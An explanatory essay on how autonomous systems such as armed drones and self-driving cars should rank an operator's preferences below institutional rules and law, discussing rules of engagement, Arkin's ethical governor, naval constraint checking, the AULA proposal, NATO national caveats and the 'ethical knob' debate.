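# Ranking individual operator preferences below institutional rules and law in autonomous systems

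## The sources of instruction: law, institution, supplier and operator

Autonomous systems, such as armed drones, factory robots, driver-assistance systems and software agents that run on language models, carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Their instructions come from several sources. Legislatures and treaties limit what a system may do, the company that built it fixed some of its behaviour in advance, the organisation that runs it adds rules, and the person operating it has preferences. The usual rule for resolving conflicts is that the institution's rules override the operator's preferences, and the law overrides both.

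In a hypothetical case, an armed patrol drone is circling a fuel depot in wartime when a truck turns off the main road towards the fence. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, allows an attack on the truck if it is a military target and forbids one if it is civilian. The unit's orders allow fire only within 500 metres of the fence, and only after a warning. The manufacturer built the drone so that its weapon stays locked until a person confirms the target. The operator, a sergeant, saw a similar truck turn out to be a water delivery last week and would like to follow this one for another two minutes.

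All four sources of instruction apply to the same act, firing at the truck, and they do not currently conflict, so the sergeant can wait without disobeying anybody. They would conflict if the sergeant wanted to fire at 800 metres instead.

### Four layers

A layer is a source of instructions with its own authority. Law, institution, supplier and operator are each a layer, and each gets its authority from a different place.

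Law gets its authority from states, which sign treaties, pass domestic statutes, and follow customs that become binding. It applies to generals and sergeants alike, and neither can waive it.

An institution such as an army gets its authority from the law and passes it down a chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, defines that chain as the succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" ties the institution's authority to the law. Similarly, a company that runs warehouse robots gets its authority over staff and machines from employment contracts and ownership, within the limits of safety law.

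A supplier cannot give orders, but it influences how a system is used through the contract and through the capabilities it builds into the product or leaves out. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US firm Anduril that can recognise and track targets and could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. Both the drone's design and the user's operating procedures restrict it, so the supplier and the institution share control. The supplier is hard to rank against the other sources of instruction, as the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models showed.

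The operator is the person who directs or supervises a particular system. An operator's authority is delegated, as when a sergeant may fire because a commander put the sergeant in that post with those orders. Operators are still responsible for how they use that authority and can be tried for it, even though they rank lowest. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a US Air Force officer's research paper on autonomous weapons, describes the theory of command responsibility as one in which commanders, and ultimately each combatant, answer for their own use of lethal force.

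In *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Williams and Scharre deny that truly autonomous systems exist outside science fiction. They describe autonomy as a capability that a system exercises within a framework of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. If they are right, what a drone may do always depends partly on the people who set it up.

The word "operator" means different things in US weapons policy and at some AI companies. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Some AI companies, including Anthropic, use the word for a business that deploys a language model in its own product, and call the person typing to the model the "user". In terms of the four layers, the AI company is the supplier, its "operator" is closest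 to an institution, and its "user" is the operator. From here on, "operator" means the person operating the system, except where the text notes that it is following the companies' usage.

### Rules of engagement and commander's intent

The 500-metre limit at the depot is part of the unit's rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from a military authority on when, where and how its forces may use force, within the law. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition from military training material, in which ROE "define the circumstances, conditions, degree, and manner" in which forces may use force or take actions that others might see as provocative.

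Military lawyers usually describe rules of engagement (ROE) as a blend of law, national policy and operational aims. Suppose the depot lies near a border. The law of armed conflict may allow a strike on enemy launchers on the far side, but the government forbids all fire across the border as a matter of policy, because it fears drawing a neighbour into the war. The brigade commander adds an operational rule forbidding fire in the valley between six and eight, because friendly helicopters use it at dusk. ROE may add restrictions to the law in this way, but they may not authorise anything it forbids. The sergeant gets all these rules on one card, which probably doesn't show whether a given limit comes from law, diplomacy or traffic control.

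The source of each rule matters when somebody wants an exception. Nobody in the chain of command can lift the legal rule. The government can lift the border rule with a phone call, and the brigade commander can lift the dusk rule on the spot if the helicopters aren't flying. If a programmer enters all three into a drone as identical "do not fire" conditions, the drone's software has no record of who may change each one.

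ROE also have to be more precise when written as code than when written for people. Trsek points out that US ROE always open by preserving the right of self-defence, but a machine cannot "feel threatened", so programmers would have to define hostile acts and hostile intent in terms a sensor can measure. Trsek thought this was feasible for air-to-air combat and for strikes on pre-planned ground targets. Fighter pilots already classify an aircraft as hostile from its radar signature, emissions, point of origin and flight profile, and can engage it at 20 or 30 miles, before they can see it. Close support of ground troops looked much harder because friendly and enemy soldiers are near each other.

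The paper made that argument in 2014 without testing any system, and one of its own case studies seems to both support and weaken it. In April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of the radar aircraft overhead knew about the helicopters but did not tell the fighter pilots. The helicopters' identification transponders had the wrong settings, and the pilots mistook the Black Hawks by sight for Hinds, Soviet-made helicopters that Iraq flew. Better rules would not have helped much, because the pilots were wrong about what they were looking at, and software that misidentified the helicopters in the same way could also have fired on them.

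No set of ROE covers everything. Commanders fill part of the gap with a statement of intent, which gives the purpose of the operation and the result they want, and is short enough that subordinates can still act on it when the plan fails. Just Security describes a situation that calls for one. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one at a time. A human crew would also ask what the strike was for. The scattered tanks are still worth chasing if the commander wanted them destroyed, but may not be if the aim was to keep the formation away from a bridge. The crew cannot use intent to claim an authority that the ROE withhold, but they can use it to decide which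 of the remaining options serves the plan.

An operator's preference has a different standing from intent, though the two can sound much alike ("go carefully near the village"). Intent is an order that stays the same when the shift changes, while a preference belongs to whoever is operating the system. Suppose a bolder sergeant takes over the drone at midnight, with the same orders and the same situation on the ground. Any change in how the drone behaves comes from preference, and whatever stays the same comes from intent, rules of engagement, law or the manufacturer's design. An institution that doesn't want the drone's behavior to change with the operator has to write a rule.

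Trsek saw uniformity as an advantage of autonomous weapons. Every combatant must follow a legal decision tree, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and may also follow a personal moral one, which may or may not agree with it. With an autonomous weapon, commanders could set the required confidence in a target's identity and vary it by type of target, and the weapon would apply their thresholds more uniformly than any group of human pilots could. It would not fire below the threshold, even if the mission failed as a result, and whoever set the threshold would be responsible for the level of risk. However, a combatant's moral tree sometimes prevents a lawful shot that nobody should take, and a uniform threshold removes that check along with individuals' bad judgment.

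### Constraints and preferences

Rules from any layer can be prohibitions, permissions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an act, such as firing on civilians. A permission allows an act without requiring it, so a drone permitted to fire on a hostile truck within 500 metres once the warning has gone out may also hold fire. An obligation requires an act. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must break off or get further input from the operator.

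Prohibitions and obligations are constraints that together determine which acts are allowed, and a preference ranks the allowed acts. Let *A* be the set of acts available to the system and *C* the subset of *A* that satisfies every constraint. The system discards every act outside *C*, however strongly the operator prefers it, and then uses the preference to choose among the rest. The sergeant's wish to wait two minutes is a preference because waiting and firing are both in *C* once the truck is close enough. A wish to fire at 800 metres is a request to change *C*, which the sergeant has no authority to change.

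Engineers can also build a system that weighs rules against its mission, by giving it a single score to maximise, with points for achieving the mission and a penalty for breaking a rule. Such a system will break any rule when the gain exceeds the penalty. For example, it would break a rule with a 60-point penalty to achieve a mission worth 100 points. Brutzman and colleagues object to reward-based methods on roughly this ground. They warn that the reward for a mission goal may outrank ethical behaviour, especially when the system has learned its rewards from data.

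Their own design keeps the two apart. A mission is a graph of goals, and each goal can end in success, in final failure or at a constraint. The vehicle takes the constraint exit when it detects that carrying on would break a rule, and this exit often leads to a different next step from the failure exit. For instance, a constraint can require the vehicle to consult a human commander before using lethal force. Software can check the whole graph and prove that no path through it lets a vehicle break a constraint.

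Such a proof is useful, but it depends on assumptions that Brutzman and colleagues state openly. The vehicle must recognise a breach before it happens, which is the kind of thing the F-15 pilots failed to do. The mission plan must also settle any competition between ethical priorities before launch, which leaves much of the ranking problem to whoever writes the plan.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

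The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would offset the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it before the deadline. The duties below come from the January 2023 text, and a later version may change them.

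The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a patrol drone that carries only a camera. For armed systems, it mainly requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior commanders must use the weapon in line with its testing, certification and training, and must get high-level approval before moving it to a use that requires it. The armed services must certify that operators are properly trained. The interface must give operators clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

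The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Some senators want more detail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe route to manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Systems would also have to comply with international law, rules of engagement, treaties and department policy.

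Neither text puts those sources in order. An operator under the directive must satisfy the law of war, the treaties, the safety rules and the ROE all at once, which works only while they are compatible. The directive also pairs "commander and operator intentions" as if the two always matched. In practice the chain of command settles any conflict between them, but the directive gives engineers no rule for doing so. It is clearer about one exception. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the high-level review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not extend to the duty to follow the law and the ROE.

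This leaves the sergeant at the depot with three practical questions. Which of the drone's settings may the sergeant choose? What should the drone do when instructions from two layers conflict? And who, if anyone, may override a constraint, whether to stop the drone from firing or to let it fire when its rules forbid it?

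## Limits that lower layers may tighten but not loosen

The sergeant at the fuel depot may hold fire when the ROE permit a shot, but may not take a shot that they forbid. The narrowing rule extends this to every layer, so a lower layer may add prohibitions but may not remove those set by a higher one. A computer can apply the rule easily, and the rule answers most questions about what a system may do. It works less well when a higher layer requires the system to do something.

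### The rule as an intersection of sets

Let *L* be the set of actions that the law allows, *R* the set that the institution's rules allow and *O* the set that the operator allows. The system may choose only actions that belong to all three sets, so the allowed set *C* is their intersection:

*C* = *L* ∩ *R* ∩ *O*

Every action in *C* also belongs to *L*, whatever the operator does. Adding an unlawful action to *O* leaves *C* unchanged, and removing an action from *O* either shrinks *C* or has no effect on it. A supplier's built-in limit, such as the weapon lock on the depot drone, would be a fourth set.

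The order of the tests does not affect the result, because an action must pass all of them. A programmer can therefore run the quickest test first, for instance by checking a drone's position on a map before analysing its video. Order would matter if the latest instruction always won, since an operator could then undo a legal limit by giving a later instruction.

The order of the tests does affect the records, though, because software that stops at the first failed test records only one reason for refusing. Suppose that both the law and a brigade order forbid a shot, but the log shows only the brigade order. The brigade commander might lift that order and expect the system to allow the shot. If people will use the log to request exceptions, the system should run every test.

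The order in which the layers are applied also affects the result if one layer's rule depends on which options the others have left. For example, "Use the gentlest option available" may lead to a different action if it is applied before the ROE check rather than after. An instruction like that is a preference, so the system should apply it only after working out *C*.

In a hypothetical example, an armed drone is escorting a supply convoy when a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun closes in from behind. The drone has ten possible actions.

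| Action | Law allows | ROE allow | Operator allows | In *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the pickup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radio the convoy to speed up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire on the pickup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the pickup by loudspeaker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fire warning shots | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fly low across the pickup's path | Yes | No | Yes | No |
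| Jam the pickup's radio | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fire on an ambulance behind the pickup | No | No | No | No |
| Bomb the village the pickup came from | No | No | No | No |
| Lure the pickup with a fake Red Cross signal | No | No | No | No |

The law allows seven of the ten actions. The rules of engagement (ROE) allow five of those seven. They forbid low passes because helicopters use the same airspace, and jamming because it would cut off the convoy's own radios. The operator then rules out both kinds of warning, which have given away the drone's position before, leaving three actions. The operator would have accepted a low pass, but it remains excluded because the ROE forbid it.

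### When a higher layer requires an action

Now suppose the brigade has also ordered the drone to protect the convoy. The gunner opens fire while the trucks are on a narrow causeway, where they cannot speed up or turn, so only firing on the pickup would protect them. But the operator, who once saw a drone hit the wrong truck, has told this one never to fire on vehicles. The drone can still watch the pickup and radio the convoy, both of which are lawful and within the ROE. The operator has only narrowed the drone's choices, as the rule allows, but the convoy does not get the protection the brigade ordered.

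One way to stop the operator from removing the last useful action is to add a condition. Let *F* be the set of actions that would fulfil the order. A lower layer may then remove actions only if at least one member of *F* stays in *C* (*C* ∩ *F* ≠ ∅).

A drawback of the repair is that the order of checking now matters. Suppose that either warning shots or direct fire would have saved the convoy. One officer forbids warning shots, and then a second forbids direct fire. Each restriction would be acceptable alone because the other option would remain, so whichever comes second breaks the condition. The system also has to predict which actions will protect the convoy, which is much harder than looking up whether a rule forbids them.

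The rule fails more plainly when *C* is empty. A drone short of fuel may face a law against entering neutral airspace, ROE against landing where the enemy could capture it, and an operator's instruction to keep away from a village on the only route home. It cannot do nothing either, because it would eventually crash. Designers can choose a default for such cases, but any default breaks at least one rule, and choosing which to break requires a ranking that the narrowing rule does not provide.

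Better engineering cannot remove every such case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill somebody whichever way it goes, to construct situations in which an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards people claim for it. The first situations involve openly contradictory goals, and later ones involve conflicts that are harder to spot. The proofs show that such situations are possible, but not how often a real system would face one.

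### Arkin's ethical governor

According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first working program that reasons explicitly about ethical rules. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and checks every proposal to use lethal force.

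The governor keeps rules from the law of war in long-term memory, and changing one requires a special "two-key" permission. It keeps the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory. Each rule has a label showing its origin, so a person reading the governor's report can tell a legal limit from a mission order. Each rule also has a switch that makes it active or inactive. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion component that handles operator overrides.

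When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through four steps:

1. It compares the robot's confidence in the target's identity with a threshold set before the mission. Below the threshold the robot may not fire, though it may move to get a better look.
2. It tests every active prohibition, from the law and the ROE alike. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the shot and reports which one.
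3. It looks for an obligation in the ROE that requires force against this target, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the robot does not fire.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

The third step makes the governor stricter than the narrowing rule, because the ROE must actively call for a shot even if it is lawful and permitted. The order of the steps also means that a prohibition always overrides a conflicting obligation, in which case the robot reports back and replans. A governor on the convoy drone would therefore have blocked the drone's shot and let the pickup keep firing if any active prohibition applied, including one that a junior officer had added to the ROE that morning.

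The fourth step starts with the most effective weapon. The program tries every release point that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition and estimates the collateral damage from the rest. It then checks the least harmful option against a table that limits collateral damage by the target's importance. The table permits none for level 1, the lowest importance, low damage for level 2, medium for levels 3 and 4, and high for level 5. If the best option exceeds the limit, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

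Arkin's group ran the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the area where the drone could attack. The governor classed the cemetery as cultural property and blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

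The taxi scenario also shows that the search falls short of its stated purpose. The program minimises damage for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that gets under the limit. The simulation gave the bomb a danger radius for civilians of 2,000 feet and a 90% chance of success against a small convoy. A Hellfire missile had a radius of 20 feet and a 20% chance. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the program stopped before testing it. Preferring the bomb may be defensible, since a failed attack also has bad consequences, but the search puts effectiveness first and minimises harm only for the weapon it has chosen.

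### Can a program judge proportionality?

The proportionality test in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nallur (2020) argues in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, that no known ethical governor could make the inferences this test requires. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the rest of the battle. For example, destroying a bridge brings much less advantage once the enemy has crossed it.

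In the prototype, the governor doesn't judge how important the target is. People decide that and fill in the table before the mission, and the program looks up their answer. The result therefore depends heavily on the table's values, which Arkin's group made up for the demonstration. A level set before launch would also stay the same after the enemy had crossed the bridge, unless somebody updated it.

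Arkin defends his approach by comparing robots with soldiers, who sometimes commit abuses under the stress of combat. Routledge, the publisher of his book on the governor, describes robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" as within reach in the future. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the governor but accepts that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. It objects that a person or machine must classify a situation before any coded rule can apply, and that classification is hardest in wars where the fighters wear no uniform.

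That objection seems stronger than the one about proportionality, because an error in classification makes every later step unreliable. The simulations can't be used to rebut it, because Arkin's group assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately and, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the test scenarios supplied the relevant information up front. Showing that robots would do better than soldiers would require error rates for both in the same situations.

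*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) raises a different worry, that the governor could become a "choke" that blocks so many legitimate attacks that armies would find the weapon useless. The paper argues this without measuring how often it would happen, but any system that can only refuse carries the risk. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the ethical programs they surveyed vetoed or ranked plans made elsewhere, and they call for programs that can also propose a different course of action. Arkin's governor does this to a small degree, since it can pick another weapon or release point and have the planner try again, but it could not propose a different road for the convoy.

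### Naval robots that ask before each step

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School avoided much of the proportionality problem by choosing to operate their robots under water. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, they observe that a robot there meets hardly any civilians and that charts already show most structures on the seabed. Hard cases are left to a person, so if an enemy submarine escapes into a marine preserve that the robot may not enter, the robot either goes home or asks a human commander whether to follow.

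The method adds constraints to ordinary mission orders. In the paper's example, a robot searches area A and takes a sample there if the search succeeds. It then searches area B, meets a second robot and returns. If it cannot get the sample, it goes straight home. The orders give the next step after each success or failure, which makes nine possible sequences before the journey home. A person can review all nine before launch and then reasonably accept legal responsibility for the orders.

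The ethical constraints are a yes-or-no question before each step: can the robot do this ethically? A "no" counts as a failure of that step, and the robot moves on to whatever the orders prescribe. In the published test, a person typed the answers, and the program aborted the mission after a "no" for area A and another for area B. The test showed that the mission logic responds correctly to the answers, but not that a robot's sensors could supply them, which is the researchers' eventual aim. They had also run the mission in a physics-based simulator, but before they added the ethical questions.

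The school's 2022 design, which gives constraints their own exit, comes closer to solving the convoy problem. Brutzman and colleagues can prove that no path through a mission breaks a constraint. They can also verify that at least one path might achieve the mission's goals and that each vehicle is capable of the goals assigned to it. A planner would then find out before launch if the combined limits had left the robot with nothing useful to do. These checks catch only conflicts visible in the plan, so they would miss a causeway that nobody had thought about.

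### Machine-checked orders in AULA

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, makes a much broader proposal. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would turn legal documents into clauses that a machine checks before each act. For armed forces, those documents include the ROE, the mission plan and the commander's intent. A planner would write an operation order in the usual format and attach a rule to each relevant paragraph. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires. Software that the paper calls a legal interlock would then allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. On a drone, a dedicated chip would enforce the decision even without a radio link.

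AULA applies the narrowing rule in several places. When one system delegates a task to another, the second can receive only part of the first one's authority. A machine-learning component trained on an officer's past decisions may restrict what the system does or request further approval, but never widen the system's authority. Some classes of attack need approval from several officers' interlocks. Each interlock holds part of a cryptographic key, and the attack cannot go ahead until enough parts are combined. If the clause requires every officer's part, the cryptography limits attacks to the intersection of what the officers each allow.

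The paper illustrates the mission plan with a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains. Four clauses run on the drone's chip and two on a remote server. When the drone loses its link, the chip keeps blocking any manoeuvre outside the plan, and the drone's authority expires at limits the plan fixed in advance. An order cancelling the mission takes effect only once the link returns. Until then, the drone could keep flying under permission its commander has already withdrawn, so the preset limits are important.

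Commander's intent is the hardest of these documents to convert, because a clause with a fixed condition can cover only the cases its drafter foresaw. If the intent is to keep enemy tanks away from a bridge, the drafter might permit attacks only within five kilometres of it, and the clause would forbid a strike on tanks heading for the bridge from six kilometres away. AULA also allows clauses that a designated person or AI model interprets at the time of the decision. By default the interpretation only informs the decision. This is a sensible way to handle cases the drafter did not foresee, but it loses some of the speed that was the reason for using a machine.

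Blycha and colleagues side with the sceptics on proportionality. They had far more capable AI models available than Nallur did in 2020, but they still allow a model only to inform judgements about proportionality and about who is a civilian. The commander and a legal officer make those judgements.

There is less evidence for AULA than for the other two designs. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims that still need a formal specification, including a proof that authority never grows as one system delegates to another. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but the results are not yet available. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they warn that badly drafted clauses could do more harm than they prevent.

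### National caveats in Afghanistan

NATO's International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan applied the narrowing rule on a large scale. It combined troops from many countries under one command, but each government could add limits for its own contingent. These limits, known as national caveats, could bar troops from leaving a certain region or from firing unless fired on first. *Comparing Caveats*, by Saideman and Auerswald, explains that each contingent had an officer who held its "red card" and could tell NATO commanders that the country would not take part in an operation. Some of these officers had to call their governments for permission first, which took time.

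The rule protected each government's power to limit what its own troops did, whatever NATO's commander wanted, but it worked much less well for the alliance. NATO generals put the number of known caveats at 50 to 80. General John Craddock, a senior NATO commander, said they increased the risk to every service member in the country and to the success of the mission. Saideman and Auerswald report that caveats and limits on troop numbers together eased the pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its troops there in 2009. Soldiers from other countries resented contingents they called "rations-consumers", which used up supplies without making much difference.

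This evidence is limited because the study drew on about 85 interviews with officials and officers and was designed mainly to explain why countries imposed caveats, not to measure the damage. It also doesn't separate the effects of caveats from those of having too few troops. But the mechanism is easy to follow. If one contingent may not fight at night and its neighbour may not leave its province, they can't carry out a joint night operation across the provincial border, though each can do plenty alone. Each government, like the two officers who between them left the convoy undefended, has imposed a limit that looks reasonable by itself.

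Some governments may also have been unwilling to send any troops without caveats. Saideman and Auerswald found that coalition governments were especially likely to impose them, because reluctant parties could demand conditions in return for agreeing to a deployment. A restricted contingent is still more useful than none, provided that commanders know what it can and cannot do. Governments could also relax their limits. *NATO at War*, an earlier paper by the two scholars, found that Canada had done so, and that rising casualties and falling government popularity were not associated with tighter restrictions.

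Unstated caveats, which more than one senior commander called "insidious", caused a separate problem because commanders sometimes discovered them only when events revealed them. Under AULA, allied countries would write their caveats into a shared contract, and each country's machines would check the same version. That could help with written caveats, but not with limits that a government prefers to keep unofficial.

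Some limits came from units in the field rather than from governments. Saideman and Auerswald describe "soft caveats", which units imposed on themselves because they expected a political backlash at home. *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014), a later book based on more than 250 interviews, reports that some contingents changed their tactical objectives with each new commander. An ally planning a joint operation therefore needed to know who commanded the contingent at the time, as well as what its government allowed.

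## What an individual operator should be allowed to decide

If designers give an autonomous system settings for the operator's preferences, they build in the kind of variation between commanders that allied planners in Afghanistan had to work around. For instance, the drone at the fuel depot could have a caution dial, which the bold sergeant turns down at midnight and the careful one turns back up in the morning. Under the narrowing rule, the dial may not take the drone outside the law or the ROE. The rule leaves open whether the army should fit a dial at all, and what the dial should control.

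### The case for personal settings

The argument for letting operators choose has three premises:

1. Some choices have no agreed right answer, so the law and the institution cannot supply one.
2. The operator is responsible for what the system does, and should therefore control it.
3. People hand decisions more readily to a system that decides as they would, and a system that nobody uses helps nobody.

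If all three premises are true, an institution should let operators set the system's preferences wherever its own rules don't settle a choice. But experts sometimes disagree about a choice that the law already settles, and several people may be responsible for the same machine. The third premise is about behaviour, so researchers can test it, and a US military programme has done so with medics. Lawyers and philosophers examined the other two earlier, mostly in the case of cars.

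### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a self-driving car with a control that sets whose life it favours in an unavoidable crash. They consider three accidents. In the first, several pedestrians will die unless the car swerves, which would kill a single passer-by. In the second, one pedestrian will die unless the car swerves, which would kill its own passenger. The third is the same as the second, but with several pedestrians instead of one.

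A human driver who did not cause the danger could probably avoid punishment for staying on course in all three cases. When the driver's own life is at stake, the defence is necessity, which can excuse harm a person does to escape a serious danger they could not otherwise avoid. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would let a programmer decide in advance to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

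The knob gives the choice back to the person whose life is at stake. Its altruistic setting favours other people, its impartial setting minimises deaths and its egoistic setting favours the passenger. Because passengers choose for themselves, the necessity defence may protect them from criminal liability, though they might still have to pay compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. The knob has no effect in accidents that don't threaten the passenger, and the car then minimises deaths.

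Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a knob with a continuous range of settings. Let *x* be the weight of the passenger's life and 1 − *x* the weight of a pedestrian's. Let *p* be the probability that swerving kills the passenger, and *q* the probability that staying on course kills the pedestrian. The car compares *x* × *p* for swerving with (1 − *x*) × *q* for staying on course, and chooses the option with the lower value.

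Suppose the passenger sets *x* to 0.6, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* falls to 0.7, staying on course scores 0.28, so the car continues towards the pedestrian. An impartial car would swerve in both cases, because the pedestrian is in more danger than the passenger.

Rearranging the comparison shows that the car stays on course whenever *q*/*p* is less than *x*/(1 − *x*). The knob quickly becomes extreme because this limit rises from 1.5 when *x* is 0.6 to 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. A passenger who chose 0.99 would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% chance of their own death.

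Contissa and colleagues question whether the necessity defence would cover such a choice, and they want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. A manufacturer whose knob allowed more would share the liability. A legal cap of 0.75, for example, would stop passengers from counting their own life as worth more than three pedestrians' lives, and they could choose only settings within that limit.

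Someone also has to choose the formula before the passenger can choose a weight. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A rule that minimizes expected deaths would keep the car on course, because staying gives 0.9 expected deaths and swerving gives 1.8. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protects whichever individual is worst off, would make the car swerve, because the highest risk to any one person would be 60% instead of 90%. Contissa and colleagues prefer to minimize expected deaths. A person who didn't know which of the four they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stays on course and 45% if it swerves. The disagreement supports the premise that some choices have no agreed answer, but the supplier or the legislature would have settled it before a passenger turned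 the knob.

### Why free choice could leave everyone worse off

Contissa and colleagues also discuss the opposing case by Gogoll and Müller, who want one mandatory setting for every car because they think personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone would do better if nobody were selfish.

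The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen. They give the yearly risk of death, per million, for one traveller who sometimes rides in a car and is sometimes in the path of someone else's.

| | Others choose impartial | Others choose egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller chooses impartial** | 4 | 6 |
| **Traveller chooses egoistic** | 3 | 5 |

The egoistic setting lowers the traveller's own risk by one in a million in either column, so everybody has a reason to choose it. Once they all do, each faces a risk of 5 in a million instead of 4. A law requiring the impartial setting would lower everyone's risk, even though cars would occasionally sacrifice their own passengers.

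Three online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran in June 2015 fit this pattern. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also disapproved of a law imposing the impartial setting. This is a problem for Gogoll and Müller because, as Contissa and colleagues point out, people might refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting and keep driving themselves. If human driving carried a risk of 20 on the table's scale, a world of egoistic robot cars would be much safer than one in which half the population kept driving themselves. Which policy saves more lives depends on how many people would refuse, and an opinion survey is weak evidence of that.

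Leaving the choice to manufacturers would not avoid the dilemma. Passengers choose which car to buy or rent, so competition would push manufacturers to protect passengers. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. But a car without one still has to do something when it can't stop in time, and its steering and braking software may favour somebody even if no engineer intended it.

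The dilemma is also milder than the problem that military settings can cause. Someone who rides in a car set to protect its passengers first is sometimes a pedestrian, and so has some interest in a rule that restrains everyone. Most drone operators will never be civilians in a village under their own drones. If operators could choose how much civilian risk to accept for their own side's safety, they might all gain from putting their own side first while the villagers bore the risk. That seems a good reason to leave this choice to the law and the institution. A setting that only puts the drone itself at risk is different, because the army that owns the drone bears the loss and can decide how much discretion to give the sergeant.

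### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, in which military commanders record their choices before a system leaves their control. It works like the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The directive is meant for systems that are hard for people to monitor, either because they act too fast to follow, such as automatic defences against cyberattacks, or because they do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, such as underwater surveillance vehicles.

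The commander prepares the directive with legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people who know the technology. In simulation, they slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that the commander can judge each decision at a human pace. They write down which missions the system may carry out, what should trigger each action and what the system must not do. In the field, the system compares its situation with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the directive's limits. It keeps a record for the commander to review once communications return. Devitt suggests starting with less controversial uses, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

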